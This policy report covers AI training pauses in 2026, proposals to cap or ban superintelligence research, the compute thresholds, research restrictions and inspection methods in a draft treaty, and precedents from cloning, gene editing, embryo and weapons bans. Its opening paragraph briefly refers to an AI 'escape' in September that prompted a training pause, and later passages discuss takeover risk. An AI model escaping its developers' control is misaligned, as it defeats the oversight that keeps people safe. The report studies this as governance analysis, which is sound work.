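AI companies briefly paused training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. After the escape in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI and Anthropic Propose Slowing the Race to Superintelligence*. These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. However, they provide little evidence about whether a ban could last for years, because the companies chose their own terms and lost only days or weeks.

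Several industry leaders asked for a slower pace across all companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to do this. Only a government can hold every company to such a pace, and competition law may prevent rivals from arranging it among themselves.

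The US government declined to stop the development of AI that would surpass human thinking. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety that has no means of enforcement. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. His refusal leaves each company to choose between slowing down alone and keeping up with its competitors.

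Outside pressure continued in October, when 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. They asked companies to disconnect powerful models from all outside networks during tests, and called for independent oversight of those tests and a register of serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, replied that the EU AI Act already gives enough protection. This is doubtful for the incidents that alarmed the scientists, because the Act largely excludes testing and development before a system reaches the market.

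These scientists wanted safer experiments, which a government could require without deciding whether to ban superintelligence. Others went further. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, by a group of popular online video makers, called for a global slowdown through international agreements. The US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but thought the situation urgently required practical solutions.

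By the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as quoted by the Japanese news site GIGAZINE. Unlike the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, they would let developers build superintelligence, and would gradually raise the limit as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew. Research on enhancing people's minds could therefore justify building smarter machines.

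## How a ban on research towards superhuman AI would be defined and checked

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, which requires some way of comparing the two. Calculators already beat everyone at arithmetic, so lawmakers would have to decide which abilities count, how far ahead a system must be and which people to compare it with. Inspectors would also need to apply the rule before a system was finished, because afterwards might be too late. A draft treaty from November 2025 avoids most of these problems by limiting computing power, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. But better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, so the draft also bans some research into such methods.

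### Comparing AI with people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% in September 2026 when it could carry forward only the notes it saved. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long sessions, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

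Whether Astra plays these games better than people therefore depends on the software around it. ARC Prize uses the simpler set-up to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

The choice of set-up can also distort how fast AI seems to be improving. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had taken the test in the plainer set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that plainer set-up. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score by changing two settings, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*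 (2026). A law that capped such scores would have to specify the settings, or a developer could stay under the cap by choosing ones that lower its model's score.

Astra is far ahead of most people in mathematics. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

A single measure of general ability has to combine such uneven results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and divides general ability into ten parts, each worth 10% of the total.

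| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

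GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, which most people do all day without effort. Newer models may score higher.

These separate scores show what a model lacks, but the total would be a poor trigger for a ban. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system passes only if it matches people across the whole profile. The hearing tests include keeping a musical beat, so a system that could design a new virus but could not keep a beat would not count as AGI. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so it cannot measure how far a system exceeds that level.

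*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes another framework, by Morris and colleagues, which rates depth at particular tasks separately from breadth across tasks. The virus designer would rate as deep but narrow. Lawmakers would still have to choose how much depth or breadth to allow.

Definitions of superintelligence differ even more. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, describes it as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. This is a much higher standard than outperforming any individual, because a company with ten thousand engineers can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone. A ban that used this definition would allow a system that outperformed every individual but not large organisations.

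### The draft agreement's limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods could well kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, supported by a technical body that would inspect computers and maintain the detailed rules.

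Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based directly on the harm, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. Under the article, the coalition therefore assumes, without needing proof of intent, that developers who exceed the draft's limits without authorisation are trying to build superintelligence.

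Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they use proxy thresholds, mostly measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
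| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Running existing models | Allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |

The limit is deliberately below the amount of training developers already do. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Many of these are free to download, so no government could recall them, but the limit on further training would stop people from improving them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better methods. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

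A low limit also covers harmless projects. The technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone else training between the two thresholds would have to submit their code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. A dispute between the two governments could therefore delay a university laboratory's work on a mid-sized language model.

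The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach the limit on clusters. At a realistic speed, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold secretly, and most of the protection against small secret projects comes from the extra time they would need to reach the ban.

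### How better methods erode the limit

The gap shrinks as methods improve. Suppose that a certain capability needs *C* operations today and that training becomes *r* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, the same capability needs

*C* / *r*ᵗ operations.

The requirement falls a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²², when *r*ᵗ = 100, so

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r*.

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years, a cluster that once needed two years could do the job in a week. The free zone would then extend up to the capabilities that the ban was meant to prevent.

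Researchers disagree about how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models in which it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate equals a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Genewein and colleagues report a sixfold yearly gain, which they attribute to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). One method in that paper was to find later models that matched an earlier model's estimated capability with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) finds published estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

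| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14.3 months) | 7.9 |
| 2.7 times (halving every 8.4 months) | 4.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

A steady yearly rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the switch from an older design to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, at the training scales of 2023. Progress may therefore come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. The gains were also much smaller for small models. One estimate of the improvement over a decade is 22,000-fold, but it might be only twentyfold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. The limit could therefore weaken more slowly as the compute needed for a given capability falls, though 10²² FLOP is still a million times more than 10¹⁶.

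The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would have to lower the limit on clusters too. If efficiency triples each year, the limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of fewer than a hundred chips may already be quite hard to find. Barnett warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to monitor gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it could be done.

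### Restricting ideas as well as chips

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the improvement of the methods themselves. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites, which would help developers evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
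- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, meaning it would have to stop. The division would decide the exact boundary between the two.

Chip research is on the list partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The ban on spreading training across clusters stops developers from getting around the cluster limit by training one large model on a thousand small clusters.

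A research ban could make the thresholds last much longer if scientists obeyed it. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, partly because such research would become a crime. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years would become about 42. Both assumptions could be wrong. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and a few gifted people might account for most of the progress, so it might not slow in proportion to effort. AI systems might also take over much of the research, which would make a shortage of willing scientists matter less.

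Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The exemption protects much of what people hope to gain from AI. But reviewers could easily have exempted the transformer as a translation tool. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with cutting the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. If reviewers had refused everything that might turn out to be general, they would have stopped much useful work on translation and medicine.

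The draft also doesn't clearly cover improvements made after training. OpenAI tripled Sol's score with two settings and no new training, so a threshold on training would not have prevented it. Article VIII lists only training methods, but its commentary also includes algorithms for running a model. Negotiators would have to decide whether to cover these algorithms. Including them could restrict ordinary software engineering, while excluding them would let developers keep improving existing models.

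### Checking compliance

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check whether researchers obey such a ban. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, and twelve are for monitoring declared organisations such as AI companies. Another five would check what known chips are doing, and the last three would keep AI systems that can do AI research, and the knowledge behind them, from spreading. The methods include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, and software that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations. Some exist in other fields, while others need years of development. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, don't verify anything but might prevent violations.

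The 2026 paper uses "restricted research" to mean only prohibited research, whereas the draft agreement uses it for both controlled and prohibited research. A reader who applied the draft's definition to the paper would wrongly think that the 28 methods were meant to expose scientists doing controlled work, which the draft allows.

Scher cites an earlier study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is half of what the draft lets anyone own without declaring it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A ban on chips alone would therefore leave many important discoveries within reach of a small group, whose experiments inspectors could easily miss.

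A discovery made on eight chips does not immediately produce a dangerous model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and checking them takes more chips. Training a very capable model takes more still, which for now means a large data centre. If inspectors at the data centres reviewed each training run for unfamiliar methods, a secret group would risk exposure by using its discovery there. The thresholds therefore make a secret discovery harder to exploit, while the research ban slows the rate at which the thresholds become outdated.

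Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a government could use them to test research ideas, and have AI systems work on those ideas, without outside review. The risk grows if AI can do the research, since a government would then need only chips and a copy of the model. Barnett adds that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. An agreement made after such a model exists would have to control far more computers than one made before.

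The small number of experts makes monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence services might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so the number to monitor is manageable only if important discoveries require experts.

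The draft's inspection system has a serious weakness, which is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be those two countries. Each would also run its own intelligence operation to check on the other, which would help, but inspections would be least dependable in the two countries where they matter most. In his later paper, Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches, which would avoid this problem if both countries accepted the judge's authority.

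### Surveillance

Checking compliance with a research ban means monitoring researchers. Under the draft, authorities could interview scientists who had worked on prohibited topics, track their employment and place auditors in their organisations. Scher's longer list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors and sting operations. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against a scientist who criticised it.

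Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could be abused in this way but think continuing the race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and conduct extensive surveillance. They suggest limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

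The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance long before it protected them. Existing surveillance is also a weak reason to add more. The suggested safeguards are better in principle, but sharing control with the US government would do little for a Chinese researcher whom her own government wanted to punish. The draft would let her home state oversee her interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, so she might be afraid to report a secret project. The draft also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but she would first have to get out of the country.

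Scher's paper is more candid about these dangers, warning that the methods could be used for political repression and to suppress legitimate research, and that some might prove undesirable. The methods also differ greatly in how intrusive they are. Monitoring software affects every employee, whereas a confidential channel for whistleblowers affects only the people who use it. A government could start with the whistleblower channel and code review, and learn how much they detect before deciding whether it needed anything more intrusive.

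### Publishing and teaching

Article VIII forbids states from helping with prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. In practice, a lecturer could no longer explain certain new AI training methods to her class, and a journal could not print them. This is more restrictive than the limits on training because it limits what people may tell each other.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend the ones they propose only on the grounds that they are necessary. They hope the restrictions will have negligible effects outside AI, but concede that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it. They cite nuclear secrecy and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering as precedents, and note that American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rules are constitutional.

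They argue for some limit on publication because an idea that makes training seven times more efficient weakens every threshold at once, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. But Scher observes that inspectors could detect some violations by reading what researchers post online, and a strict ban would lead those researchers to stop posting. Short descriptions of a method are also easy to leak, so the rule might restrain honest scientists more than determined ones.

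The halt could also harm safety research. The draft would end it only once scientists had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Until then, they could still study existing models, but findings about why a model behaves as it does might also help someone train a better one. Safety researchers might therefore have to keep secret results that other scientists needed to check. The coalition could let approved scientists read such results confidentially, which would preserve some checking, though a closed group is more likely to share the same mistakes.

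### Vague boundaries

Much of Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically". A tenfold saving in computing would surely count as dramatic, but a 20% saving might not, even though five 20% savings together roughly triple efficiency. The draft's definition of AI is also very wide. Scher and colleagues admit it is "possibly too broad" and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

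The ban's wording is broad because researchers could otherwise design around it. A ban that named only today's language models would encourage people to look for another route to superintelligence, possibly one that needed fewer chips. Broad wording can cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, whereas numerical limits are more precise but become outdated.

To make the definition usable, the draft lets researchers ask the technical body whether a project is allowed. This partly answers McCarthy's demand for a definition that would tell a graduate student whether he was guilty. The student could get a ruling before starting, provided the officials replied quickly and understood his field. But he and the officials might not know what his experiment would lead to, and Scher acknowledges that predicting the later effects of research is difficult.

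The definition of prohibited research can also change while someone is working. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could widen it at once for thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. Such speed may be necessary when a discovery makes small clusters dangerous, but it fits poorly with criminal penalties, because a student could begin a lawful experiment on Monday and be breaking the law by Wednesday. A fairer version would let the student stop and report the work without punishment. The draft requires secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but it leaves the penalties to each country and does not promise immunity to anyone who relied on an earlier ruling.

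## How research bans in other fields work

Joy, Yampolskiy, and Scher and colleagues all defended limits on AI by citing existing limits, such as those on biological weapons, human cloning and nuclear secrets. A precedent supports their case only if the new ban would share the features that made the old one work. To find those features, one can ask what harm justifies a limit, what distinguishes the forbidden act from permitted ones, how violations are detected, what benefit people give up, and whether the limit has held.

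### Human reproductive cloning

To clone a mammal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and let the egg develop into an embryo. Researchers in Scotland tried this with 277 sheep's eggs and got one healthy lamb, Dolly, born in July 1996. Human reproductive cloning would mean putting a cloned embryo into a womb, and the child would be nearly a genetic copy of whoever supplied the cell. In therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo and never implant it.

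The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep had a failure rate that nobody would accept with children, and many people also felt that copying a person violated human dignity. Within a few years, more than thirty countries had banned human reproductive cloning.

Nearly every government at the United Nations opposed reproductive cloning, but some wanted a treaty that would also ban therapeutic cloning. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* page records that a committee voted in November 2003 to postpone the treaty, by 80 votes to 79 with 15 abstentions. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) described it as non-binding.

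The United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments that oppose therapeutic cloning can read this as a total ban, while those that allow it can argue that their laboratories protect human life. In the record of the debate, South Africa's delegate called the ambiguity deliberate. Britain's delegate blamed the loss of a binding treaty on countries that would not let others decide for themselves about therapeutic cloning, while Costa Rica's blamed a small group that had rejected any mention of human life.

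The ban on reproductive cloning rests on national laws. A DNA test could prove that a child was a clone, but someone would first have to suspect it. Few people lose anything by the ban, since most infertile couples have other ways to become parents and many countries still permit therapeutic cloning.

There are no reliable reports of a cloned baby. A company linked to a UFO religion announced one in 2002 but never produced evidence. Legal bans may be only part of the reason for this absence, since the United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning and no cloned baby is known to have been born there either. Scientists did not clone a monkey by Dolly's method until 2018, so for two decades the difficulty of the procedure probably did as much as the laws to prevent human cloning.

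### Heritable genome editing

Heritable editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so the resulting child may pass the change, including any mistakes, to later generations. Ordinary gene therapy changes cells in one patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

As Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed at a summit in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had found the project in a public register of clinical trials just beforehand, with no help from inspectors. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning but had not disclosed it publicly.

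Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so a court jailed He Jiankui for three years for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), a summary of a talk by Stanford law professor Hank Greely, adds that He has left prison and continues gene-editing research without government support.

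The Science Council of Japan warned that Japan also had no way to punish a scientist who repeated He Jiankui's experiment, because its embryo guidelines had no criminal force. In July 2026, parliament passed a law against putting an edited embryo into the womb of a woman or an animal. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Scientists may still do basic research on disease, but they must submit a plan and wait 60 days, and the government can order them to change or suspend it.

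In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments meant to produce a child from an edited embryo, so no one can legally start one. Companies may still do laboratory work with their own money. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York firm that tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with hereditary diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar work, and Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also mentions Bootstrap Bio.

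A ban that still allows research therefore lets its opponents gather the evidence they need to end it. This is an advantage if the evidence is honest, because without research nobody could learn whether the reasons for the ban still applied. But critics doubt that the companies will limit themselves to disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that their real business is improving babies. Tie denies this about Origin. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, fears that patients will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable genome editing, but that the law in some countries is unclear. In South Africa, lawyers disagree about whether the section of the health act that prohibits reproductive cloning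 also covers editing.

How much patients lose under a ban depends on how well embryo testing already works. If both parents carry a cystic fibrosis mutation, each embryo has a 75% chance of avoiding the disease, so doctors can usually find a healthy one to implant. Couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder are extremely rare. Other couples can produce healthy embryos but have bad luck. Nicole Ezra, who has invested in Origin with her husband, has a mutation that leads to bowel cancer, and each of her embryos has a 50% chance of inheriting it. After several rounds of fertility treatment, they got one healthy embryo, but she miscarried.

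Editing an embryo would help her only if it worked reliably, and scientists cannot yet check whether it has. They can test a few of the embryo's cells, but testing all of them would destroy it. If the edit missed an untested cell, that cell might grow into the organ that the edit was supposed to protect.

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) sets out how they would enforce it, with stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. The organisations repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to the companies.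 Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that there is no medical need for the technique. The Ezras would dispute this.

The ten-year period is a guess at how long the technical problems will last. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that scientists who had called for a moratorium in *Nature* after He's experiment wanted it to depend on conditions. Conditions fit the reasons for a moratorium better than a fixed period does, since nobody can set a date for ethical consensus. The three organisations also have their own interests to protect, because their members work in genetic medicine and they warned that a premature attempt could damage the whole field's credibility.

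The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan question the ban itself. They argue that emerging ways to reverse an edit undermine the long-standing objection to heritable changes, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversal could spare later generations, but it might come too late for the first edited child. No births of edited children have been confirmed since the three in He's project.

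### The 14-day limit on growing embryos

British law forbids growing a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak is a faint band of cells that marks where the body will form. Before the streak appears, an embryo can still split into twins, so some philosophers thought there was not yet an individual to protect. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. The limit was a compromise between supporters of the research and people who thought it wrong to use embryos as material.

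Warnock wanted a rule that officials could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Laboratories need a licence and must keep records that inspectors can read. The 14-day rule is a more stable proxy threshold than a cap on training compute, because a 14-day embryo is at much the same stage whatever equipment grew it, while 10²⁴ operations can train a more capable model every year.

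For a quarter of a century, the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because embryos died in the laboratory long before the deadline. Then in 2016 two teams kept some alive for about 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than technical limits. Many scientists think that studying embryos for longer would help them understand miscarriage and congenital disorders.

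Support for the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in research weakened once it began to restrict what researchers could do. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities, according to Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has since recommended letting researchers apply case by case for an extension, up to a maximum of 28 days. Only Parliament can change the law, and it has not done so.

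An opponent of embryo research could fairly call this a broken promise, because what scientists can do with embryos has changed since 1984 but embryos themselves have not. Warnock's defenders can answer that a compromise has to be open to revision, and that this one is being revised in public, with licences still in force.

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously, they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the 14-day limit and the ban on implanting research embryos remain.

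Scientists can also lawfully work around the 14-day limit by building embryo models from stem cells, since there is no fertilisation from which to count the days. CiRA (2026), a stem-cell institute at Kyoto University, notes that these models are growing more complex and surviving longer, and that Japan revised its guidelines after the international society revised its own in 2025. A Japanese panel has applied the limit to embryos from laboratory-grown sperm and eggs, according to Hiroshima University, although nobody can yet make such cells from human stem cells.

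### Biological and chemical weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Because this general-purpose criterion does not rely on a list of forbidden microbes, it also covers organisms that were unknown in 1972. The ban covers development but does not mention research. A scientist who wants to make an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax and may also need to study how it kills, so a ban on research would have stopped much of the defence against the disease.

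The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped bring it into force and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant.

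The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same criterion and does have inspectors. Under this criterion, a city may buy tonnes of chlorine to purify water, but an air force that drops a barrel of it on a town has used a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers newly invented chemicals. The nerve agent Novichok was not on the treaty's lists when attackers used it in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was still plainly illegal. The member states added Novichok to the lists the following year so that inspectors could monitor it.

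Inspectors can use the size of a chemical stockpile to help judge its purpose, which they cannot observe directly. A few grams of sarin are suitable for a laboratory that tests gas masks, but several tonnes in artillery shells are not. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets each country keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Its members also objected to police use of aerosols containing chemicals that act on the nervous system, but they did not restrict medical research on those chemicals.

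By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But Syria kept using sarin and chlorine after it joined in 2013, and someone made or kept Novichok without declaring it. Countries have complied with the chemical weapons ban better than with the biological one, probably because inspectors enforce it and because armies had already found chemical weapons clumsy.

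### Dangerous pathogens and mirror life

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it from birds. An American advisory board first asked the scientists to withhold the details, then changed its mind, and both teams published their papers in 2012. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds. Critics thought this benefit was small compared with the risk that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic.

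The American government has mostly responded by restricting its grants. From 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. An executive order in May 2025 again paused federal funding, this time for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and ended it altogether in countries such as China and Iran. The term covers work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious and could have serious consequences for society. The White House was supposed to issue a new policy within 120 days but missed the deadline. The order also called for a plan to cover privately funded laboratories, which the government's grant rules barely affect.

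The order defines the research by its aim or its result. This definition captures the danger better than a list of viruses would, but a virologist often can't predict whether a mutation will make a virus stronger. If she finds out only after the experiment, the rule can require her to stop and report the result, but it's too late to prevent the experiment.

Many of life's molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, and living things use only one. Mirror life, which does not exist yet, would be built from the reversed forms. Chemists can already make some of these molecules. A bacterium made entirely of them might escape the viruses that prey on bacteria, and it might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could barely detect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science* and proposed that nobody create such an organism unless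 strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

Their proposal sets a clear limit, a cell that can live and reproduce, and it gives up little benefit because chemists remain free to make mirror molecules, which may become useful drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025. Scientists still argue about earlier steps, such as building a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, which would help drug makers but also bring a mirror cell closer. The restraint remains largely voluntary. It has held so far, but it hasn't really been tested, because nobody was expected to make a mirror cell for at least another decade.

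### Nuclear secrets and the Asilomar guidelines

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who never saw a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act forbids communicating this information, which another country or a terrorist could use to build a bomb.

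In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland that used public sources and interviews to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

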